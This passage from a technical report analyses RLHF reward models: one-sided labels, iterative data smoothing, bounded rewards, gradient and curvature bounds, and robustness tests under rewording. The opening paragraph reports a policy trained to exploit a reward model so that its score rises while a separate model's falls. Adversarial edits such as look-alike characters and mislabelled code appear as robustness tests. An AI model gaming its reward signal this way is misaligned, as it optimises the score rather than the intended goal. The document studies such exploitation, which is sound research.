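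Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B directly through its tokens, leaving the prompt out of the reward model's input. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier right tail. The attacked model's reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack is artificial, because an ordinary RLHF pipeline would include the prompt in the reward model's input. But Assumption A.1 covers every possible response, including those the attack produced.

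### One-sided labels and repeated epochs

The range also depends on how long the reward model trains. When labelers prefer one response in every comparison with another, the gap between their fitted rewards keeps growing during training, as with the separable data discussed earlier. This is the usual case in language-model data, since labelers rarely compare the same two responses more than once.

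*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The first has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. Labelers compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the difference in reward between the first two responses. The single comparison gives an estimate of the first response's reward minus the third's that is plus infinity with probability 73% and minus infinity with probability 27%. If the estimate is minus infinity, a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses the third response, even though its true reward is 0.

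Collecting more data does not help if the coverage stays this uneven. In their Theorem 2.2, each of n comparisons involves the third response with probability 1/n, so that response appears exactly once about 37% of the time. The wrong response wins 27% of those single comparisons. The probability of both events is therefore about 10%, consistent with the theorem's lower bound of 9% on the probability that the fitted rewards have an arbitrarily large expected loss.

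Stopping early limits this effect. Starting from equal rewards, one gradient step changes each response's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses, so the reward of a response with one comparison can change only a little. In experiments, reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training.

Their proposed method, iterative data smoothing, also changes the labels during training. After each epoch, it replaces label y with

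(1 − β)·y + β·(the model's current probability for that label).

Suppose the label is 1, the model's probability is 73%, and β = 0.7, the value in their neural-network experiments. The new label is 0.81, and the loss for this pair is smallest at a reward difference of 1.46 rather than at infinity. The rewards for frequently compared pairs should reach roughly the right values before the labels change much, while the labels for rarely compared pairs should drift towards 1/2 before the rewards have moved far.

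This depends on stopping at the right time. Theorem 3.3 shows that the continuous-time process comes to rest only when the reward difference is zero and the label is 1/2, so running it forever would erase everything the model had learned. The theorem guarantees accurate rewards only while β times the training time is well below 1, and with β = 0.7 a single epoch is too long. In the experiments, the test loss still kept falling until training converged, helped by restoring the best checkpoint after each epoch. This is evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem does not explain it.

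The method makes extreme margins less likely but does not bound reward values. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward family parameterised by a neural network "may not be bounded", although Theorem A.2 in their 2023 paper assumes that it is.

Some losses are designed to widen the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how the developers of Llama-2-Chat and UltraRM subtracted a margin from the reward difference before applying the logistic function, with a larger margin when labelers reported a stronger preference. With a margin of 2, the winner must lead by 2 more points to reach the same loss. At large differences, those 2 extra points divide the slope of the loss by about 7.

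### Does the exponential factor belong to the problem?

Suppose two responses differ in reward by 10 points and labelers compare only those two. The Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimate, implies that estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 2.2 million comparisons. This minimum is proportional to 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the reward difference. The linear bound in Lemma 3.1 grows as 1/γ², and with all other constants set to 1 it would require about 49 billion comparisons. One of its two factors of 1/γ is therefore unavoidable for unbiased estimates, and the other comes from the proof.

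A more careful proof can remove the extra factor for linear rewards. It weights each pair in the data matrix by the pair's slope at the true rewards, which gives a matrix H that reflects both the information in the comparisons and their noise. The proof relies on self-concordance, the same limit on changes in slope that a local guarantee would use. If each fitted difference is within 1 point of the true one, no slope changes by more than a factor of e.

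The error weighted by H is then of order √(d/n), with no factor of γ. Since H is at least γΣ, the usual error weighted by Σ is at most of order √(d/(γn)), so the number of comparisons needed falls to the 1/γ rate. The proof still needs enough data to ensure first that the fitted differences are within 1 point. For a network, the proof also leaves the α2/γ part of the residual term unchanged, because that part already has only one factor of 1/γ.

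In a logistic bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a success or failure whose probability is a logistic function of a linear score. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury et al., 2020) uses self-concordance to move the exponential constant out of the main term of the bound on the learner's losses and into a term that matters less over time. But these losses are differences in the probability of success, so a large error in the score matters little when both probabilities are close to 1, although it would count in full in a bound on reward error.

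Choosing different comparisons can also remove the other factor of 1/γ. Suppose nine more responses lie between the two, at intervals of 1 point. Labelers can compare each response with the next, and adding the ten estimated differences gives an estimate of the full difference. Each comparison is fairly even, with a slope of about 0.2, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 51,000 comparisons in total, instead of the 2.2 million needed when comparing the two responses directly.

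Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in SE-POPO, an algorithm for online RLHF, in which the policy generates new responses for labelers to compare as training proceeds. Earlier algorithms often compared these responses with ones from the original model. Once the policy is much better than the original, labelers prefer its responses nearly every time, so the labels no longer show which of its responses are best. SE-POPO periodically replaces the model that generates the second response with the improved policy. It makes about R replacements, where R = 2α0 is the width of the range of true rewards.

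Theorem 4.5 shows that the number of comparisons needed for a policy loss of ε grows as R⁷/ε², ignoring the dimension and logarithmic factors. Exponential growth in R, which earlier work had conjectured might be unavoidable, can therefore be avoided when one can choose the comparisons.

But the improvement matters only for wide ranges. Other factors being equal, R⁷ is larger than e^R for R between about 1.2 and 21. At R = 14.2, the width measured for GRM-Gemma2-2B, R⁷ is about 120 million and e^R is about 1.5 million. Squaring the error factor in the paper's account of earlier proofs gives e^(2R), which exceeds R⁷ once R is above about 6.6. The theorem also assumes choice probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general classes.

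Their experiments support the reasoning about which responses to compare. After three rounds of DPO, comparing two responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91% against the starting model, while comparing one current and one original response gave 89%. The average rewards differed much more, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The table prints these two averages the other way round, but that contradicts the text and the main results.)

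For a reward model trained on a fixed dataset, the value of D matters less than the reward differences within the pairs that labelers compared. Reward estimates can be accurate over a wide range if chains of fairly even comparisons connect the extremes. If the data contain only lopsided pairs, estimating the size of their reward differences takes many comparisons, and a better proof cannot remove that requirement.

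### Limiting the rewards

Developers can also try to limit the rewards directly. In the table, c is the chosen limit, u is the network's unrestricted output, and label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − s.

| Method | Does the value bound hold for every input and parameter vector? | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the output to between −c and c | Yes | Unreachable if any true difference exceeds 2c |
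| Output c·tanh(u/c) | Yes | Unreachable if any true difference is 2c or more |
| Penalise squared scores | No | Reachable, but the estimated differences are too small |
| Penalise the mean score | No | Differences unaffected |
| Label smoothing | No | Reachable, but fitted differences stop at log((1 − s)/s) |

Only the first two make the assumption true, and they restrict which preferences the model can express. With rewards between −1 and 1, no response can beat another more than 88% of the time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the range that Nika and colleagues assume, the limit is 73%. If real preferences exceed the limit, the true reward is outside the class and the guarantee no longer applies as stated. Nika and colleagues analyse this kind of mismatch for linear rewards and find that it adds a constant term to the bound on the policy's loss, which more comparisons don't remove.

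Clipping scores while training the reward model prevents it from learning from some pairs. If the network gives both responses scores above c, the clipped scores tie and the gradient is zero. Clipping also creates a kink at c, where the second derivative does not exist. A developer can avoid both problems by clipping scores only when training the policy, but then the reward model that Theorem A.2 describes remains unclipped.

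The penalties and label smoothing apply to the training pairs, so they do not limit the score of an unusual response or of another network in the ball. They can still bias the estimates considerably. If the training loss for each comparison includes 0.01 times the sum of the two squared scores, a pair with a true difference of 10 gets a fitted difference of only about 3.4, even with unlimited comparisons. With label smoothing at s = 0.05 instead, the fitted difference is about 2.9.

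A penalty on the mean score removes only offsets, which do not affect γ. It may also discard useful information that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in those offsets. They trained matched reward models with and without a term that pulled each prompt's mean score towards its mean human rating. In the larger of two model sizes, the term raised the average rating of responses selected across prompts by 0.118 points, while accuracy within prompts fell from 76.1% to 75.3%. A developer who wants to control the offsets can therefore pull mean scores towards mean human ratings instead of zero.

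Bounded scores can also slow policy training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's responses. Dividing all rewards by 10 divides V by 100 and multiplies this lower bound by about 4.6. Developers can undo a uniform rescaling by normalising the scores, but this does not restore distinctions that a bounded scale has compressed.

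This compression can be strong. In *Apertus 1.5*, 86.5% of the preferred responses in almost 246,000 preference pairs scored between 4.9 and 5.0, partly because the developers had picked the best and worst responses from models of very unequal ability. If all of a policy's responses scored in that range, V could be at most 0.0025.

A bounded output function also adds curvature, which is a further drawback for Theorem A.2. If a linear reward u has features of length at most L, passing it through c·tanh(u/c) leaves the gradient bound at L but raises the curvature bound from zero to 0.77·L²/c, provided the ball is large enough for u to reach the most curved part of the function. The ratio α2/α1² is then 0.77/c, which must be below 16γ to meet the first part of the earlier condition for a useful bound.

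| Limit c | Ratio α2/α1² | Largest ratio allowed | Strongest preference the model can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 168% | 88% |
| 2 | 38% | 28% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.07% | 99.995% |

The ratio exceeds the limit once c is above about 1.8. A larger c allows the model to represent stronger preferences, but Theorem A.2 then gives no useful guarantee, even for a linear reward inside the tanh.

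## Checking the bound on gradients

A large gradient bound α1 is not always bad for Theorem A.2. The condition for a useful error bound limits the curvature relative to the gradient, so a steeper network is allowed to curve more. A large α1 does more harm in a local version of the proof, where it determines how much the slope of the logistic function can change between the trained and the true parameters.

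Multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound on α1, and computing gradients for a sample of responses gives a lower bound. In a deep network, the two bounds can differ by many orders of magnitude.

### The product of spectral norms

Take a plain network with L layers and no bias terms,

r = W_L·φ(W_(L−1)·φ(… φ(W_1·x))),

where W_L is a single row and the activation φ is zero at zero and never has a slope above 1, as with ReLU and tanh. Backpropagation computes the gradient for layer k as the outer product of two vectors, and its length is the product of their lengths. One vector is the input that reaches the layer. Each earlier layer can stretch this input by at most its spectral norm, and φ cannot lengthen it. The other vector is the derivative of the reward with respect to the layer's output. It passes backwards through the later layers, and each of these can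 also stretch it by at most its spectral norm. Hence

‖∇ of r with respect to W_k‖ ≤ ‖x‖ × (product of the spectral norms of all layers except k).

The length of the full gradient is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of each layer's gradient. With 32 layers and an input of length 1, the upper bound on this length is 5.7 if every layer's spectral norm is 1, and 12 billion if every norm is 2.

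A parameter ball of radius B only requires the squared norms to sum to at most B². The product of all L norms is largest when they are equal, at (B/√L)^L. For L = 32 and B = 100 this is about 10⁴⁰, which is also the largest possible reward for an input of length 1. The gradient for each layer has one factor fewer, so α1 is √L·(B/√L)^(L−1), or about 3 × 10³⁹.

This value is the exact maximum gradient length over the ball. A ReLU network with one active unit per layer and a weight of 17.7 in every layer lies in the ball and has a gradient of that length.

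Keeping the weights in a small ball around their pre-trained values can still leave a very large bound on the gradient. If every layer starts with a spectral norm of 1, moving the weights by a total distance of 17 can raise every norm to 4. The bound on the gradient is then about 3 × 10¹⁹.

At any particular weights, the product can greatly overstate the gradient. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 independent random weights with a typical size of 0.02 has a spectral norm of about 2.56, and 31 such layers give a product of 4.5 × 10¹². But the matrix stretches an average vector by a factor of only 1.28, and ReLU then shortens the result by about √2. After 31 layers, a typical vector is about 5% of its original length. A vector would grow by the full product only if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural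 Networks* (2018) gives an older, cruder version of the limit that uses only the size of the largest weight. If no weight exceeded 0.02, that version would limit the norm of each of these layers only to 82.

### What normalisation layers change

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which prevent this kind of growth in the reward. RMSNorm, a common type, rescales a vector of d numbers to length √d and then multiplies each entry by a trainable scale weight. With a width of 4,096 and scale weights of 1, every output has length 64. If such a layer comes just before the final score layer, the reward cannot exceed 64 times the length of the score layer's weight vector.

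Normalisation is less helpful for bounding the gradient. When a normalisation layer directly follows a weight matrix, the matrix's length has almost no effect on the output. Dividing the matrix by 10 therefore makes the gradient ten times longer, because the same absolute change to the matrix now matters ten times as much. A ball centred on zero contains arbitrarily small matrices, so no finite α1 exists under exact normalisation. Implementations add a small constant ε to the mean square of the vector's entries to avoid dividing by zero. This makes α1 finite, but the normalisation layer's slope can still reach 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

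In most language models, normalisation follows a sum of several layers' outputs, not a single matrix. The ball also contains parameter vectors that make this sum close to zero, so the problem remains. A ball centred on the trained weights avoids this problem if its radius is small compared with the size of the weights.

Attention layers, which let each token of a text draw on the others, have their own formula. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) derives one for the loss of a model with a single attention layer:

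gradient length ≤ √2·X + (√2/2)·X²·x_last·σ.

X and x_last are upper bounds on the size of the matrix of token vectors and the length of the last token's vector, and σ is the spectral norm of the matrix that produces the layer's output. For 100 tokens whose vectors have length 64, X can be 640, which makes the second term 18.5 million times σ. This limit applies at given weights, and one that held across a ball of weights would be larger.

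### Measuring the gradient at the trained weights

To measure the local value, one runs a response through the model, backpropagates from the reward itself, and takes the square root of the sum of squared derivatives over all trainable weights. The gradient should be computed separately for each response, because averaging gradients over a batch partly cancels them. Dropout should be off, and the sum should use 32-bit arithmetic so that rounding doesn't discard billions of small terms. The largest value in the sample is a lower bound on α1.

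For a pairwise comparison, one backpropagates from the reward difference instead. The average squared length of these gradients equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the data matrix Σ.

A first lower limit on α1 requires no backpropagation, because the derivative of the reward with respect to the score layer's weights is the final feature vector h, which the model computes anyway. If normalisation gives h a length of 64, then α1 is at least 64, and including the other layers' gradients can only raise this limit. In the earlier local-guarantee example, with α1 = 1 and the true parameters a distance of 17 away, the slope could change by a factor of e³⁴. With α1 = 64, the factor is e²¹⁷⁶, so a local proof would have to limit the change in each pair's reward difference in some other way.

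Training logs are a poor substitute for measuring the reward gradient directly because they record the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the preferred response outscores the rejected one by more. When the preferred response is 5 points ahead, a reward-difference gradient of length 100 produces a loss gradient of length only 0.67.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, a reward model's loss gradient was longer when the two responses' final features were farther apart. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, pairs that test reasoning had the shortest gradients on average. Good and bad answers in such pairs may differ by only one step, so the model gives them similar features. A single constant α1 therefore doesn't capture the large differences in gradient length between kinds of comparison.

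The link between feature distance and gradient is exact for the score layer. For the layers below it, Xie and colleagues assume that two responses with similar final features also have similar derivatives of those features with respect to the weights. This is another unproven smoothness assumption, since two unrelated texts could have the same features but different derivatives. Their training method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the ratio of its feature distance to the running average of that distance. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category by over 5%, but it rescales the loss and, like gradient clipping, does not limit the gradient of the reward.

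Most published gradient norms come from training models other than reward models. In *SoFT* (2026), which fine-tunes language models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, the average logged norm was between 0.77 and 1.66 in the first tenth of training and between 0.18 and 0.64 in the last tenth. These figures depend on how the training software scales the loss.

Gradients for single examples can be much longer. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports them for RoBERTa, an older language model, trained to classify sentence pairs with LoRA, a method that changes only small matrices added to the network. The median length was 13.68 for examples on which annotators mostly agreed and 52.67 for contested ones. Part of this gap probably comes from larger prediction errors on contested examples. But the prediction error can multiply the derivatives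 of the model's outputs by at most √2, so for half of the contested examples those derivatives have a spectral norm of at least 37.

Computing time is a limited obstacle. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) computed per-example gradient norms for every layer of a 111-million-parameter language model during training. For larger models, *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) saves time by using only the layer nearest the output. A check on Mistral-7B supported this shortcut for comparing the winner's gradient with the loser's. For α1, the gradient of one layer is still a valid lower limit, but it may miss most of the total. Someone who needs only a few thousand measurements can run full backward passes instead.

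### When the text changes instead of the weights

Some arguments depend on the input-Lipschitz constant instead of α1. Covering-number arguments use it to show that a finite set of functions comes close to every reward function in a class, because a function that changes slowly is nearly determined by its values on a grid. Robustness arguments use it to show that a small edit cannot change the score much.

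For the plain network, the product of all L spectral norms is an upper limit on this constant. Power iteration computes each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the stretching factor settles. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound is conservative partly because it would hold for any activation with slopes between −1 and 1, while ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1.

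The product of spectral norms also doesn't account for which units can be active together. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is 2 because it covers the case where both hidden units are active at once, which never happens.

With many units, there may be exponentially many combinations to check. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no known algorithm is efficient for all such networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to all p-norms. It also shows that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the running time is a power of the network's size, with an exponent that must grow in proportion to the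 number of inputs.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer ReLU network to within a fixed factor is NP-hard, because it requires distinguishing a constant of zero from a positive one, which is already hard. These are worst-case results, and sampling can still give lower bounds.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of image classifiers. The upper bound was the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The lower bound was the largest spectral norm, over a sample of images, of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training began.

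They argue that the lower limit is much closer to the true value for inputs near the data. In a two-dimensional example, the training points gave 135.8, a dense sample of a million points gave 144.2, and the product gave 389.1. For ResNet18, a smaller network, they took the 1,000 images with the largest derivatives and mixed them together. The mixtures had larger derivatives than ordinary images, but less than twice as large. This is good evidence about inputs between known images but weaker evidence about inputs chosen to exploit the model, and nobody can densely sample a space of 150,528 pixel values.

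The sampled constant also grew during training, by a factor of 63 in a small network of width 256. Its value depends on when training stops, as does the range of a reward model's scores.

Khromov and Singh found that applying their method to all of ImageNet would take nearly as much computation as a full training run, because each image requires derivatives for 1,000 outputs. A reward model has only one output, so a single backward pass gives its gradient with respect to both the token vectors and the weights. Anyone measuring α1 can therefore get the input gradient with almost no extra computation.

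Those results predate 2025 and concern image networks, but newer work on language models also relies on sampling. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the product as a loose bound and uses an estimate that is not strictly a Lipschitz constant. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) measured input derivatives for Llama 3 but rescaled them to between 0 and 1. The rescaled values can be used to rank training methods, but not as the constant in a theorem.

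*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) samples models from a ball around the initial weights, which is closer to the theorems' setting, and estimates each model's input constant from pairs of inputs. Both the average and the largest estimate rose mildly as the ball's radius grew to 0.174 in one test and 0.189 in another. These tests covered only one type of attention matrix in two or three layers.

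Random sampling is also unlikely to find the worst models in a ball. A random change to a 768-by-768 matrix has a spectral norm of only about 7% of its Frobenius norm, whereas for a rank-one change the two norms are equal. The mild increase therefore describes typical models near the starting point and does not give an upper limit for the whole ball.

### Attention and the length of the text

In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of transformed token vectors. The layer computes the weights by applying softmax to scores of the form xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are token vectors and A is a matrix that combines the layer's query and key weights. The gradient is hard to bound because the scores multiply one token vector by another. Softmax itself is not a problem, since its Lipschitz constant is 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves this and finds values as high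 as 0.4995 on attention scores from Qwen3-8B.

Kim and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant for any p-norm. A case with three one-number tokens, 0, R and −R, shows why. If the score for two tokens is their product, the token at 0 has a score of zero with every token, so it gives each a weight of 1/3. Moving it slightly shifts weight from one distant token to the other, and its output changes at a rate of (2R² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without bound as R increases.

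Normalisation layers restore a finite constant by keeping the token vectors that enter attention within some radius R. For masked attention, where each token draws only on itself and earlier ones, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the constant is at most

√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²·R⁴·(n + 1) + n).

Here n is the number of tokens and V is the matrix that transforms them. In one of the tested models, the token vectors have an average length of about 21.5. With R set to 21.5 and both norms equal to 1, the limit is about 8,000 for 100 tokens and 36,000 for 2,000 tokens. R can grow within a parameter ball, because the scale weights in the normalisation layers are trainable.

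The limit grows like √n, and the local constant grew at this rate on inputs that Castin and colleagues designed to be sensitive. On ordinary text, it grew only like n^(1/4) in BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, but in the pre-trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also had token vectors with larger norms. All their texts had at most 100 tokens. Extrapolating from 100 to 2,000 tokens multiplies the constant by 2.1 at the n^(1/4) rate and by 4.5 at the √n rate, but the pre-trained GPT-2 result makes this risky.

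These experiments predate 2025 and used small models. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still gives only bounds that grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. Among larger models, the weights vary widely. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) reports the spectral norm of the product of query and key weights in each layer. Its average over layers is 4.9 in Mistral-7B, 198 in Llama-2-13B and 584 in Llama-2-70B, where one layer reaches 1,786. A constant measured on one model therefore cannot be relied on for another. These norms also leave out the scale weights of the preceding normalisation layer, which multiply the attention scores too.

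### Scores under rewording

Developers can also test sensitivity directly by rewording a response and scoring it again. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the comparisons in RewardBench, using edits that should not change which response is better. It tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven output a score, and three generate a verdict as text. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the edits for three of the scoring models.

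| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Letters replaced with look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
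| Answer formats swapped in maths problems | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |
| Correct code labelled "bad", wrong code "good" | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% |

Swapping the formats exposes a flaw in the original test. Every correct maths answer in RewardBench is in a LaTeX box and every wrong one is under a heading, so a model can rank them partly by format. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning, so errors by the reward models may not explain all of the fall in accuracy in that row. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

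Accuracy also does not reflect score changes that leave the ranking intact. Wu and colleagues plotted the scores and found large changes even for some edits that barely affected accuracy. To compare models, they mapped scores to the range 0 to 1 with the logistic function. On this scale, a rise in raw score from 0 to 2 appears as 0.38, and a rise from 8 to 10 appears as 0.0003. The size of a plotted change therefore depends on each model's arbitrary offset, so one cannot read a Lipschitz constant from the plots.

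They then trained a model with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat comparisons, the edits lowered this model's accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, down from 15.3 without the penalty, but its accuracy on the unedited comparisons also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. On edited comparisons, the new model was more accurate for chat and reasoning but slightly less accurate for safety. The penalty reduces sensitivity along the directions it covers, and to some extent along others, but it doesn't enforce a bound on the gradient.

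Later tests use similar edits with different measures. *Reward Auditor* (2025) adds statistical inference to judge whether a change in a model's preferences is more than chance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) covers newer models, including Skywork-Reward-V2, and counts how often an edit reverses a correct ranking. This can reveal instability that is hard to see from the change in accuracy. If a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly and an edit reverses 9 of those and 8 of the other 10, accuracy falls by only one point, but the edit has reversed 10% of the correct rankings.

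*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies the idea to models that score a robot's progress from images. It keeps the robot's movements fixed, rewords the goal several times, and counts how often one wording yields a score that means failure and another a score that means success. Adding more wordings can only raise this count, so comparisons between models need to use the same number of wordings.

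Two process reward models, which judge the steps of a solution, did well in *Reward Under Attack* (2026). Rephrasing or lengthening a solution changed their scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But a small change on a bounded scale can correspond to a large change in reward. If one treats such a score as a probability, going from 0.9 to 0.999 corresponds to a rise of 4.7 points in a Bradley–Terry reward.

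### Which distance between texts?

Rewording tests measure only the change in score. To get a Lipschitz constant from them, one also has to choose a distance between texts.

The simplest distance between two texts is the number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Different texts are then at least 1 apart, so any reward model whose scores span a range D has a Lipschitz constant of at most D. A Lipschitz assumption adds information only if its constant is much smaller than D. A good reward model should not have such a small constant, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong and inserting "not" can reverse a piece of advice.

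A distance based on meaning would avoid this problem, but it would put an exact paraphrase at distance zero. Even a tiny change in score would then make the constant infinite. In practice, people measure meaning with another neural network. Wu and colleagues used one to check that some of their automatic edits stayed close to the original text. A score change divided by such a network's distance depends on that network as well as on the reward model.

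Measuring distance between the reward model's own token vectors matches the theory for neural networks. This works well for replacing one token with another. But inserting one word at the start of a 500-token response shifts every later token, so a trivial edit can produce a very large distance. The constant must also hold for vectors that lie between tokens and match no text. A rewording test can therefore give a lower limit on the constant but not an upper limit, however many scores stay stable.

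Replacing a single token can also give a lower bound on α1, even though the test leaves the weights fixed. If the token occurs only once in the text and the token vectors are trainable, replacing it has the same effect on the reward as keeping the text and overwriting the token's vector with the replacement's. If the reward changes by Δ and the two vectors are a distance t apart, the gradient in the parameters must have length at least Δ/t somewhere between the original and the altered weights. α1 is therefore at least Δ/t for any ball that contains both sets of weights. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, replacing one single-token answer with another changed the score by 14.2 points, so α1 is at least 14.2 if those two token vectors are 1 apart.

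## Checking the bound on curvature

The curvature bound α2 limits how fast the reward's gradient can change as the weights move. It is zero for a linear reward, so it measures how far a network is from linear, the case where the theory works well. It is the hardest of the three bounds to check, because the Hessian of a network with 6 billion weights has 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### Kinks and products of weights

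A network with ReLU units has no finite α2. For example, let r = v · ReLU(wx) with v = 1 and x = 2. The derivative with respect to w is 2 when w is positive and 0 when w is negative. Between w = −0.001 and w = 0.001, the gradient changes by 2 over a distance of 0.002, a rate of 1,000, and this rate grows without limit as the two points approach zero. Measuring the Hessian with automatic differentiation does not reveal the problem, because the software treats the second derivative of ReLU as zero and gives a spectral norm of 2 for positive w.

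Smoothing the kink makes α2 finite but possibly large. The function log(1 + e^(kz))/k stays within 0.69/k of ReLU, and its second derivative peaks at k/4. Setting k = 100 therefore gives a close approximation to ReLU, but with a second derivative as high as 25. Many language models use gentler functions such as GELU and SiLU, whose second derivatives peak at 0.8 and 0.5.

With smooth units, α2 is finite on any ball but grows with the weights. In the two-weight network r = v·tanh(wx), the largest entry of the Hessian is proportional to v. With inputs up to 2, α2 is therefore 15.5 for a ball of radius 5 and about 31 for a radius of 10. Adding a layer makes α2 grow much faster. In r = v·tanh(u·tanh(wx)), the second derivative with respect to w contains the product v·u², because each differentiation brings out a factor of u. For the ball of radius 5, α2 is then at least 150, and doubling the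 radius multiplies it by roughly eight.

For homogeneous networks, such as a linear network with L layers, depth alone can rule out a useful bound. Multiplying all weights by c multiplies the gradient by c^(L−1), so lengthening the weight vector θ changes the gradient at a rate of (L − 1)/‖θ‖ times its length. It follows that α2·B is at least (L − 1)·α1 on a ball centred on zero. The condition for Theorem A.2 to be non-vacuous requires α2·B < 16α1, so every smooth network of this kind with 17 or more layers fails it. (Transformers do not scale this way, because they contain normalisation layers.)

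### The reward's Hessian and the loss's Hessian

Most published curvature measurements are of the training loss. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, called the sharpness, can be very different from α2.

The proof of Theorem A.2 splits the loss's Hessian into an outer-product part and a second-derivative part (the Gauss–Newton split). Only the second part contains the reward's Hessian, and at the true parameters its average approaches zero over many labels, even if the reward is strongly curved.

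For example, suppose the tanh network's true weights are w = 0.5 and v = 1, and labelers compare the inputs 2 and 0 many times. At these weights, the sharpness is 0.28, while the reward's Hessian for the input 2 has a norm of 2.81. Sharpness can also exceed α2. If a linear reward gives equal scores to two compared responses whose features are 10 apart, the sharpness is 25, while α2 is zero.

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) gives a formula for the largest eigenvalue of the outer-product part in two-layer linear networks. Under an assumption about the data, it is ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. With one unit and the input 1, the reward is r = vw and this sum is v² + w², the squared length of the reward's gradient. The sum grows with the weights, but the norm of the reward's Hessian is always 1. A study of this eigenvalue therefore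 provides information about α1.

*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) also concerns the loss. For smooth networks, it derives an upper bound on sharpness that increases with the size of the output layer's weights, so it recommends keeping those weights small. The same advice makes sense for α2 in the tanh network, where v is the output weight, but the theorem does not bound the reward's Hessian.

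The loss's Hessian does give one usable lower bound on α2. Its outer-product part is nonnegative in every direction, so negative curvature can only come from the second-derivative part. If the Hessian of the comparison loss, without weight decay, has an eigenvalue of −ν, then α2 is at least ν/2.

### Measuring the reward's curvature

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of the Hessian H from products of H with vectors, without storing H. For a given response, it starts with a random unit vector u with one entry per trainable weight. Each step computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, takes its inner product with u, and differentiates again to get Hu. The next step uses Hu, rescaled to length 1, as the new u. The length of Hu never exceeds the spectral norm, so stopping early still gives a lower bound on α2.

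The check should record the length of Hu instead of the more common uᵀHu, because the reward's Hessian can have large eigenvalues of both signs, which can cancel in uᵀHu. For r = vw, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so uᵀHu can be zero at every iteration, while the length of Hu is 1 from the start.

The Lanczos method combines the successive vectors and usually needs fewer matrix-vector products than power iteration, but it may have to store all the vectors. Each vector for a model with 6 billion weights takes up 24 GB at 32 bits per entry, so power iteration is often more practical.

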